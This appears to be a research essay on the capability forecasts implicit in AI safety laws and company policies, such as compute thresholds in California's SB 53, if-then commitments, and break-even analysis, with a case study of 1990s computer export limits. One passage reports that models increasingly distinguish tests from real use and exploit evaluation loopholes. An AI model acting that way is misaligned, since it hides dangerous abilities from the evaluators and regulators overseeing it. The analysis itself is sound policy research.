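# Implicit Capability Forecasts in AI Safety Policies and Regulations

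## Why rules about future AI contain predictions

Safety policies and laws for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) set out what a developer must do once an AI model becomes large enough, or capable enough, to cause serious harm. AI companies began to publish such policies in 2023, and the European Union and several American states have since passed laws. Most of these rules concern models that did not exist when the rules were written. To decide when a duty should begin, the drafters had to make assumptions about what future models would be able to do, how soon, and how anyone would find out.

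SB 53, a California law of September 2025, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computer operations, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer whose model falls below that threshold has no safety duties under the act for that model, however dangerous it may be. The act will therefore protect the public from dangerous models only if they need that much computation to train, and continue to need it even as engineers find ways to get the same ability with less.

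That condition already looks doubtful. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some record-setting ones, had used less than 10^26 operations. This shows that a model can reach the front of the field without crossing the act's threshold. Anthropic's strongest models may still be above it, however, so the disclosure does not prove that the act misses the models that matter most.

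### Triggers, thresholds and if-then commitments

A trigger is the condition that brings a duty into force, such as a quantity of computation, a test result or a date. A regulatory trigger is one that lawmakers or regulators have written into a binding rule. SB 53 uses a compute threshold, which is a trigger set by the number of calculations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the number per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would need about 116 days.

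California's legislators count the operations used in the first long training run, later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), and reinforcement learning (training by reward). They also had practical reasons to count operations. The act directs a state agency to review its definitions every year, with a preference for ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training starts. A count of operations does well on all three, but computation harms nobody by itself, so the count is useful only as a sign of something else.

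SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases such a model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A large frontier developer is one whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

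Company policies mostly use a different trigger, the capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do. A responsible scaling policy is a company's written plan for strengthening its safeguards as its models grow more capable. The name comes from Anthropic's policy, and people now use it loosely for similar documents at other companies. The plan centres on if-then commitments. As Anthropic (2026) describes the principle, if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, for example in the biology needed to make a weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

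If-then commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model develops a dangerous capability, rely on predictions even though they name no date. They assume that the company will be able to tell when a model has the capability and that the safeguards will be ready by then. These predictions are harder to notice than a date would be, but the promise is worth something only if both are correct.

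### The policies and laws

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published policies of this kind as of December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Three of the twelve are most relevant here.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and the company began applying the third level to some models in May 2025. In February 2026, the company restructured the whole document and released it as version 3.0.

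OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability, and while it is still developing a model with Critical capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, has Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR's December 2025 survey lists version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

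The first government rule was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 uses the same threshold. The EU AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, above which general-purpose models face stricter requirements. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

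Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Hochul signed a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as California's law. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that adds yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). It also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

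### What makes a forecast embedded

An embedded forecast is a prediction that must be roughly true for a rule to work as intended, whether or not the people who wrote the rule stated or believed it. For example, a legislator may vote for a compute threshold without having any opinion about algorithms, but the threshold will still fail if algorithms improve fast enough.

SB 53 also contains a stated forecast. The legislature's findings say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The embedded forecast is that such models will not be very dangerous until the legislature acts again. The two forecasts are compatible only if the legislature acts before these models become very dangerous. The act provides for a yearly review, with the first recommendations due by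 January 1, 2027, but the California Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature would have to enact. The act therefore also assumes that a yearly review followed by a new statute will be fast enough to keep up with the danger from models below its threshold.

A goal is also an embedded forecast when the rule cannot work unless someone achieves it. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top" in which other companies adopted similar policies. The policy could have governed Anthropic's own models even if none had, so this was only a goal. Anthropic also hoped that by the time models reached the higher capability levels, people would see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. The policy depended on this help. According to a RAND report on the security of model weights, which Anthropic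 cites, protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. By Anthropic's account, governments then acted slowly, which was one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in 2026.

The 10^26 threshold in SB 53 also owes much to political compromise. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined the same figure with a training cost above $100 million and would have let a new state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, according to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. An Assembly analysis of SB 53 calls it "narrower than its predecessor", and legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. In an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53's author defended the threshold by pointing out that companies above it were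 spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. New York's amendments brought its act closer to California's, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates, so the number there may reflect a wish for matching rules more than any view about danger.

A number with this history still contains a forecast. The history is evidence about what its drafters believed, and it may change the best reading of what they intended. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned and on which SB 53 draws, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to derive them from a clear statement of the outcome they want. If the outcome is protection from dangerous models, SB 53 depends on danger beginning above 10^26. If the outcome is to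 cover rich companies at the frontier and spare everyone else, the act depends only on such companies training at least one model above that line. The second prediction is much weaker, and Anthropic's disclosure does less to undermine it. It is not quite enough, though, because the act's main safety duties attach to individual models, so a company could count as a frontier developer and still have none of these duties for a dangerous model trained with less compute.

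### Six kinds of embedded forecast

The predictions that these rules need fall into six kinds, and most rules need several at once.

| Kind | What it predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level | How capable models will be | OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology has work to do only if models become able to help novices make known biological threats. |
| Timing | When a capability will arrive | New York's start date is early enough only if no model needs the act's duties before January 2027. |
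| Order | Which danger comes first | OpenAI's two steps fit events only if models can help novices with known threats before they can help experts create new ones. |
| Proxy | What the measured quantity says about capability | SB 53 needs training compute to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. |
| Measurability | Whether tests will give a clear answer | Anthropic's if-then commitments need tests that show whether a model has crossed a threshold. |
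| Lead time | How long developers will have between a warning and the moment when safeguards must be working | A threshold that calls for stronger security needs the company to finish the work before thieves want the model. |

Compute thresholds and capability thresholds have nearly opposite weaknesses. Developers can usually count FLOP fairly precisely, but it is unclear what the count indicates about a model's capabilities. Capability thresholds are defined by the abilities people fear, but it is uncertain whether anyone can detect those abilities. The contrast is imperfect because capability tests can also be proxies. A short virology quiz, for example, is only an indirect measure of the ability to help someone make a weapon.

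Anthropic's experience with biological risk illustrates the detection problem. In 2023 the company expected its thresholds to be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. By 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The slow studies created a lead-time problem in addition to the measurability problem, and better tests would not fix it unless they were also faster.

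A model's behaviour can also make a test unreliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Policymakers who set a rule's trigger are therefore, in effect, predicting how much warning there will be.

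An if-then commitment can work without predicting when a capability will arrive. But it depends heavily on lead time, the interval between the first warning signs and the point when safeguards are needed, because serious work on safeguards may not begin until a test detects those signs.

### Two measures of capability

Checking any of these forecasts against events requires a measure of model capability. METR's time horizon expresses capability as a task length. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or at a stricter rate such as 80%. A time horizon of two hours at 50% therefore means that the model has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that the model itself runs for two hours.

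The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single scale for comparing models over time (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which lets it compare models that have no benchmarks in common. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

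Scores of this kind can change when measures of training do not. Pretraining loss, one such measure, records how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, though the evaluation set-ups differed. A rule triggered by pretraining loss would have treated the three models alike.

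## How to infer a forecast from a rule

There is no established method for finding the forecasts implicit in AI rules. The five steps below combine two existing methods. One is a planning technique that RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed for the United States Army. The other is a method economists use to infer what regulators value.

1. State the rule's purpose as an outcome in the world.
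2. List what must be true for the rule to bring that outcome about.
3. Turn each item on the list into a claim with a quantity and a date, so that events can contradict it.
4. Find the value of that quantity at which the rule would stop making sense.
5. Compare the result with earlier drafts, official analyses and what the authors said at the time.

Suppose that California's SB 53 is meant to protect the public, which requires models below its threshold of 10^26 operations to be fairly harmless. The implied forecast might be that for the next five years, nobody will be able to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Suppose also that training a dangerous model took at least 10^27 operations when the act passed, and that this minimum falls as algorithms improve. If it fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, it would reach the act's threshold after five years. If it fell faster,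 the act would start to miss dangerous models sooner. The five years and the starting figure are invented, but the calculation shows how to get from a threshold to a rate that researchers can try to measure.

Only the fifth step gives evidence about what the drafters believed. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues advised California's policymakers to prepare to replace the metric behind a threshold, as well as to update the number. The legislature then required a yearly review of the act's definitions. The drafters therefore probably knew that a count of operations might stop being a good sign of danger. But neither the advice nor the review clause includes a rate of 1.6 a year, so it would be wrong to call that figure the legislature's forecast.

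### Load-bearing assumptions

Any rule depends on many things being true, most of them trivial, so the second step needs a way to pick out the ones that matter. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) had the same problem when they helped the Army plan for the decades after the Cold War. Their *Assumption-Based Planning* defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans, and calls it important if its negation would significantly change those plans. In a later book with the same title, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing".

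The test can give surprising results. The Army assumed it would fight alongside the forces of other nations and spent heavily on preparing for this, but the assumption was not load-bearing, because the plan would have stayed the same if the Army had fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the plan was in serious trouble if they were not. SB 53 does not depend on developers continuing to use today's kind of chip, because the act counts operations whatever machine performs them. Its load-bearing assumption is that dangerous models need more than 10^26 operations, since the legislature would need a different trigger if that were false.

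Dewar and colleagues look for unwritten assumptions in statements that reflect a choice. A plan to stress offensive operations makes sense only in some circumstances, so it is evidence of what the planners expect. A plan to produce soldiers of the highest quality provides little evidence, since no army would aim for the opposite. Likewise, a company's promise to develop AI responsibly is nearly useless for inferring its forecast, while a promise to test its models every six months is useful because a different interval would suit a different pace of progress.

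Analysts identify an unstated assumption by weighing the evidence for it. They note where the plan relies on the assumption, how the plan would suffer if the assumption proved false, and whether the plan includes a response in that case. Speeches, testimony, earlier studies and conversations with the drafters can help. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit, and the doctrine's developers agreed to the list. Among the examples the team published, only the implicit ones were arguably important. This is a single case, but it suggests that someone who collects only the forecasts stated in a law may miss the most important ones.

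Planners then identify which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them fail within the planning period. For each one, they choose signposts, observable events that show the assumption is failing. They also take shaping actions to protect it and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner on a restaurant patio, a forecast of rain is a signpost, booking a table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

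There is little evidence that the technique improves plans. Its developers concede that no short-term test can prove a planning method's worth, and they mainly cite planners who found it useful. They have had some concrete successes. In 1987 they found that a proposed Army doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army changed the doctrine to address this explicitly.

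### The assumptions behind tests for dangerous abilities

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) does a similar exercise for the tests that company safety policies depend on. To assess an existing model, a developer lists the ways it could cause harm, designs proxies for the harmful tasks, and tries to get the model to perform these proxies. For future models, the developer looks for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and plans to stop when a model shows them. The paper identifies three assumptions behind the tests of existing models and seven behind the forecasts for future ones.

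| What must be true | Models concerned | Barnett and Thiergart's judgement in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every way the model could cause harm | Existing | Perhaps justifiable for misuse by people, much harder for models that act on their own |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task | Existing | Potentially justifiable for misuse, unclear for models that act on their own |
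| Testers have brought out the model's full abilities | Existing | Perhaps justifiable for misuse, unclear for models that act on their own |
| Testers have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Future | Not yet justifiable for misuse, not feasible for models that act on their own |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities well | Future | Same difficulties as with existing models |
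| Dangerous abilities cannot appear without the precursors | Future | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
| Testers have fully brought out the precursor abilities | Future | Same difficulties as with existing models |
| Precursors appear early enough for testers to catch them | Future | Nobody can robustly justify this |
| Testers track everything that increases capability | Future | May be feasible, especially if developers must report honestly |
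| Forecasts made from the tests are accurate | Future | No track record exists |

If-then commitments depend on timely warning, so their most important assumption is that precursors appear early enough. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no method exists to predict how large the gap between a precursor and a dangerous ability will be, or whether there will be one. Both may come from the same underlying improvement and so arrive together. A model may also go from having few of the precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale.

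The third step of the procedure makes this assumption more precise. Suppose a developer tests its model each time the training compute doubles. A precursor that emerges just after one test will go unnoticed until the next, by which time the compute has nearly doubled. The developer can be sure of catching the precursor in time only if the dangerous ability needs at least twice as much compute, the test works, and training stops at once. More frequent tests reduce the gap in compute needed between the precursor and the dangerous ability, but they do not help if the dangerous ability can appear without a precursor.

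The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. An assumption that nobody can justify may still be true, so the paper gives much more reason to doubt that tests can prove a model safe than to think that any particular model is dangerous. The paper concludes that regulators should make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and should halt development where the defence is inadequate.

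### The break-even probability

Even a rule that works may cost more than it is worth. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends break-even analysis to regulators who cannot quantify a rule's benefits. The regulators calculate how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs, then consider whether benefits of that size are plausible. Such cases came up often at the White House office that reviews federal regulations, which Sunstein had recently run.

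For a rule against a rare disaster, the hardest figure to estimate is usually the probability. Let p be the probability of the disaster without the rule, H the harm it would do in money, and e the share of that harm that the rule would avert on average. The expected harm without the rule is p × H, so the expected benefit of the rule is p × e × H. If complying with the rule costs C, the rule is worth having when

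p × e × H ≥ C, which means p ≥ C/(eH).

The value C/(eH) is the break-even probability. Suppose a rule costs $10 million and would avert a tenth of a $100 billion harm. Then eH is $10 billion, and the rule is worth having if the probability of the harm is at least 0.1%. If the harm were only $10 billion, the break-even probability would rise to 1%. The cost and the probability must cover the same period, so a yearly cost gives a yearly probability.

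The next table gives the break-even probability of the same $10 million rule for other values of the harm and of the share averted.

| Harm | Rule averts 1% | Rule averts 10% | Rule averts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.002% |

Cheap rules are easy to defend partly because few people would call it reckless to assume a 0.01% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. But the calculation is only as good as its inputs. In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that an agency can reliably set upper and lower limits on a risk it can't estimate. Officials tend to dismiss unlikely catastrophes, and his examples include the failures to foresee that terrorists would use jet planes as weapons and that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown.

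Such neglect can greatly change the answer. Suppose an AI disaster would have a 99% chance of costing $1 billion and a 1% chance of costing $1 trillion. An official who considers only the typical case will set H at $1 billion and conclude that the $10 million rule breaks even at a 10% probability of disaster. But the average harm is about $11 billion, so the true break-even probability is about 0.9%, assuming the rule averts a tenth of the harm in either case.

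### One rule, many beliefs

Sunstein's method is for officials who have yet to decide, but an outsider can also use a decision as evidence of what the officials thought. In 2014, for example, the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although by Sunstein's estimate the measured costs exceeded the measured benefits by at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. The department cited unmeasured benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child. If it thought the rule was worthwhile, it must have valued those benefits at $200 million or more.

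This works for the cameras because the measured costs and benefits leave only one unknown, whereas AI rules usually leave at least three. Two legislators might both vote for the $10 million rule and expect it to avert a tenth of the harm from a disaster. One expects a disaster to do $100 billion of harm and gives it a probability of 0.1%. The other expects $10 billion of harm and a probability of 1%. Both find the rule just worth its cost, so nobody can tell from their votes which of them is more worried about AI. Their harm estimates may even assume the same number of deaths and differ only in how much money each legislator would spend to prevent one.

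The same decision fits many combinations of beliefs and values, which economists call an identification problem. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) explains that researchers who infer one from observed choices usually have to assume the other, and recommends asking people for their probabilities directly. For rules, that would mean publishing the forecasts along with the text.

Attempts to infer an agency's aims from its decisions go back at least to the economist Daniel McFadden. His 1975 theoretical paper, *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, develops a method for finding a decision rule that an organisation behaves as if it were following, even if its officials had no such rule in mind. In an empirical paper with the same title, McFadden (1976) applied the method to the freeway routes that the California Division of Highways selected. He tested how the agency weighed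 costs against benefits and whether politics affected its routes.

Later researchers used the approach to study what regulators would spend to prevent a death. *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) examined decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on asbestos, pesticides and toxic air pollutants. For 31 asbestos products, it used the cost of a ban and the number of cancer cases the ban would prevent to estimate the cost per case at which the agency switched from banning a product to allowing it. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) had earlier examined 242 decisions in a similar way, each on whether farmers could keep using a given pesticide on a given crop.

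| EPA decisions | Implied value of preventing one cancer case | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | $49 million | Van Houtven and Cropper |
| Pesticides, risk to the people who apply them | $35 million | Cropper and colleagues |
| Pesticides, risk to people who eat the food | $60,000 | Cropper and colleagues |
| Air pollutants, before a 1987 court ruling | $16 million | Van Houtven and Cropper |
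| Air pollutants, after the ruling | $194 million | Van Houtven and Cropper |

The pesticide figures are in 1986 dollars and the others in 1989 dollars. For comparison, studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs put the value of a life at about $5 million.

The two pesticide figures are a real example of the identification problem. The EPA acted as if preventing a cancer in someone who sprays crops were worth nearly 600 times as much as preventing one in someone who eats them. Cropper and colleagues suggest that the agency may have cared more about a small, identifiable group of people who each faced a high risk, or that officials may have distrusted the estimates of consumers' risk, which assumed that food carried the most pesticide residue the law allowed. The first explanation is about values and the second is about beliefs, and the decisions alone cannot show which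 is right.

The air pollution figures have a third kind of explanation, which is a change in the law officials had to follow. In 1987 a federal court ruled that the EPA had improperly considered costs when it set these standards, and told it to ignore costs until it had reached an acceptable level of risk. The implied value of preventing a cancer then rose twelvefold, though nothing suggests that officials had come to value life twelve times as much. An outsider who knew only the decisions would have mistaken the legal constraint for a change in officials' values.

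A list of what safety measures cost is weaker evidence than any of this. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) collected estimates for 587 measures, counting any strategy that reduces the chance of early death in some group. Tengs and colleagues found a median cost per year of life saved of $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for toxin control. Their definition could include measures that nobody had chosen, so the figures do not show what regulators were willing to pay. Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, objects to using these data to argue that federal regulation amounts to the "statistical murder" of 60,000 Americans a year.

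### Bargained and copied thresholds

All these methods assume that somebody weighed costs against benefits, but legislatures often do not work like that. If SB 53's threshold was a political compromise and New York copied it, neither number reflects a belief about when AI becomes dangerous, and a break-even calculation for either act would produce a precise forecast on a question the legislators never considered.

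Studies of other regulators disagree about how much this matters. Cropper and colleagues found that comments from environmental groups made the EPA more likely to ban a pesticide and comments from growers made it less likely. But the implied value of preventing a cancer among people who apply pesticides stayed between $32 million and $39 million whether or not the calculation included the comments, so lobbying did not significantly change the trade-off between cost and risk. *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* (Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) compared the planned route of California's high-speed railway with alternative designs and found that the planners had a strong preference for political support. In that case, the preferences that the method recovered included politics. Separating politics from belief is probably even harder in AI law, because a legislature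 may pass only one act, whereas the EPA made hundreds of similar decisions about pesticides.

The objection is much weaker against embedded forecasts, because these do not depend on what anyone believed. If two town councils set the height of a flood wall by splitting the difference between their proposals, the wall still protects only against floods below that height. Likewise, a compute threshold that legislators copied or traded for votes protects the public only if dangerous models lie above it. Researchers can therefore still test the threshold against events, and lawmakers can learn from the result whether they need a new one.

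This reply does not support the claim that California's legislators predicted anything about 10^26 operations, and it does not justify calling them bad forecasters if the threshold fails. It also does not make New York's threshold independent support for California's. If one state copied the number from the other, the threshold will fail in both laws if it fails in either, and their agreement is no evidence that the number is right.

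The reply also depends on knowing the rule's purpose, and legislators who compromised on a rule may have had different purposes, such as protecting the public and covering only the richest companies. An analyst who can choose the purpose can make almost any rule look foolish or wise. When the record doesn't settle the purpose, it is safer to give the forecast for each plausible one.

### What narrows the inference

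Rejected options are some of the best evidence about beliefs and values, because they set an upper limit, while the adopted rule sets only a lower one. In 1982 the EPA chose a standard for benzene leaks from existing plants. According to Van Houtven and Cropper's data, the standard would prevent 0.31 cancer cases a year at a cost of $0.68 million, or about $2.2 million per case. The agency rejected a stricter option that would have prevented another 0.014 cases for an extra $5.64 million, or about $400 million per case. If the agency was weighing costs against cancers, it valued preventing one case at between $2.2 million and $400 million. By combining this decision with others from before the 1987 ruling, the researchers narrowed the range to between about $2 million and $30 million.

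The same reasoning applies to the probability of an AI disaster. Suppose the legislature that adopted the $10 million rule had rejected a stricter draft, which would have cost another $100 million and averted another tenth of a $100 billion harm. The stricter draft would have been worth its extra cost if the probability was above 1%. The legislature adopted the rule but rejected the stricter draft, so it acted as if the probability was between 0.1% and 1%. If it expected a harm of only $10 billion, the range becomes 1% to 10%. A rejected draft therefore narrows the range of beliefs for any given estimate of the harm, but it doesn't solve the identification problem.

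Who rejected a provision also affects what forecast we can infer from its absence. The vetoed SB 1047 would have given a state agency the power to reset the compute threshold, and SB 53 dropped that power. The legislature had passed SB 1047, so it had been willing to let an agency change the number. The omission may reflect what the governor would sign more than anyone's confidence that 10^26 would remain a good threshold for years.

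Exemptions also imply forecasts. SB 53 excuses smaller companies from the safety framework. If the act's purpose is to protect the public, this is harmless only if those companies rarely train models that need a framework, or if the act's lighter duties are enough for them. However, legislators wanted to spare these companies the burden and warned in the act about their future models, so the exemption is better evidence of that wish than of a belief that small developers are safe.

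Revisions are most useful when the reason for them is known. The 1987 court ruling lets readers separate the effect of the law from the officials' own priorities. Similarly, when Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it named expectations that had failed, including clear test results and faster action by governments. But these are the company's own reasons, and it had commercial interests in the outcome. What authors wrote when they adopted a rule is usually better evidence of their forecasts than what they wrote later, when they knew how events had turned out.

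The costs that people accept are informative only if they bear those costs themselves. C in the break-even formula should therefore be the cost that the decision-maker took into account. When a legislature imposes a rule on others, that may be much less than the total cost of compliance. A company that delays a profitable model because of a safety test gives up substantial profit, which is real evidence that it takes the danger seriously. If it only promises to delay some future model, it has given up almost nothing yet, so the break-even probability is close to zero and the company could make the promise even if it thought the danger very unlikely.

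## Checking past predictions in computer export controls

Most AI laws are too new to check their embedded forecasts against events, but American export controls on computers have a longer record. From the early 1990s to 2006, exporters needed a government licence to sell a computer to certain countries if its speed exceeded a limit measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The government raised the limit seven times in less than eleven years.

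Officials calculated a computer's rating from its hardware, mainly the speed of its processors and the length of the numbers they handled. The speed was "theoretical" because it was the maximum the hardware allowed, regardless of how fast the machine ran real software. An MTOPS rating measures operations per second, while the FLOP thresholds in AI laws count total operations.

### The two forecasts behind a limit

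The controls were meant to keep potential adversaries from using fast computers for nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other military work. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, asked what had to be true for this to work. One condition was that some country of concern had the skill to use such machines. The other two are forecasts that depend on where the limit lies:

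- Important military work needs a computer faster than the limit.
- Adversaries cannot get a computer that fast in some other way.

Over time, better algorithms reduced the computing power that a given task needed, and former supercomputers became widely available. Goodman and colleagues therefore looked for a range in which a limit could still be useful. The range started at the power of the fastest computer that adversaries could get regardless of the controls, and ended at the power needed for the least demanding important military task that required something faster. They estimated what a task needed by asking the people who did it for the least powerful machine they could manage with.

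The lower end was harder to define because some computers are only partly controllable. Goodman and colleagues looked at a machine's size, age and price, how many the maker had sold, whether it sold them through dealers, and whether buyers could upgrade them without help. In 1994, for example, Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor computer for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer could buy the small one legally and add processors later without telling the company. The researchers assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale, by which time many were in use and a second-hand market had developed.

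### How long each limit lasted

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers, the third of which included China, Russia and India. The table shows the stricter limit for that tier, which applied to military buyers until 2000 and to all buyers after that. The first two limits predate the tiers and come from Goodman and colleagues. The 1996 limit comes from *Export Controls* (1998) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The 1999 limit comes from a Bureau of Export Administration rule (1999), and the rest come from later GAO reports, including *Export Controls* (2002). The growth figures are calculated from these dates and limits.

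| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Time to the next row | Increase to the next row | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 2 years 8 months | 7.7 times | 2.1 times |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1 year 11 months | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 3 years 6 months | 3.3 times | 1.4 times |
| August 1999 | 6,500 | 1 year | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 5 months | 3.0 times | 14 times |
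| January 2001 | 85,000 | 1 year | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years 3 months | New unit | New unit |

The table leaves out one short-lived step. According to *High Performance Computers*, a Commerce Department report, the limit for military buyers reached 12,500 before it rose to 28,000.

Overall, the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months. Officials at the time estimated that chip performance doubled every 18 months, and computers improved faster than chips because manufacturers also put more chips in each machine. But the limit rose by 20% a year in one period and fourteenfold in another, and hardware did not improve that unevenly. The pace of the increases is therefore better evidence about politics and delay than about technology. In 1993, for instance, the Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS but settled on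 1,500 in negotiations with Japan, the other main producer.

The first limit, the 195 MTOPS that the United States and Japan agreed on in 1991, showed early signs of being out of date. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them instead. In February 1993, a Silicon Graphics employee asked President Clinton to raise the limit because the company's workstations (powerful desktop computers) now exceeded it.

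### The Stanford forecasts

Goodman and colleagues put the lower end of the useful range at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995. They expected it to reach 4,800 in 1996, 7,600 in 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. Important military tasks, including radar imaging and weather forecasting, clustered at around 7,000 MTOPS and again from 10,000. Basic nuclear weapons design and code-breaking needed much less computing power, so these traditional reasons for the controls no longer justified them.

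The government relied heavily on the study when it set new limits in January 1996. For third-tier countries, it chose 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. By the study's estimate, adversaries could already get computers more than twice as fast as the military limit. If that limit was meant to deny them computing power above 2,000 MTOPS, the second forecast was already false when the limit was set. A low limit could still be useful if it was only meant to make officials look closely at suspicious sales, as Goodman and colleagues acknowledged.

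The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was more plausible, but only in the short term. The study projected that the fastest uncontrollable computer would run at 4,800 MTOPS in 1996. The limit could last two years only if that speed grew by no more than about 21% a year (4,800 × 1.21² ≈ 7,000), but the study forecast 58% growth between 1996 and 1997. The government's main source therefore implied failure in about a year, yet the limit was still in force in September 1998.

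Goodman and colleagues had warned that detailed projections were unlikely to be accurate for much more than a year, and recommended reviewing the limit at least annually.

Their forecast for 1997 also depended more on whether two years was the right delay than on any guess about future technology. Under their two-year rule, the computers that would become uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming on the market in 1995. The figure of 16,000 MTOPS by the end of the decade did require extrapolation, and it seems to have been about right or too low. In October 2000, the government said that computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS were widely available (Federal Register, 2000). However, it was defending its own new limit, so this is not independent confirmation.

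### A dispute over whether the forecasts came true

In September 1998 William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told a Senate subcommittee that events had confirmed the 1995 study. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), he said manufacturers had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000. By then, the average desktop computer exceeded the 195 MTOPS that had defined a supercomputer five years earlier.

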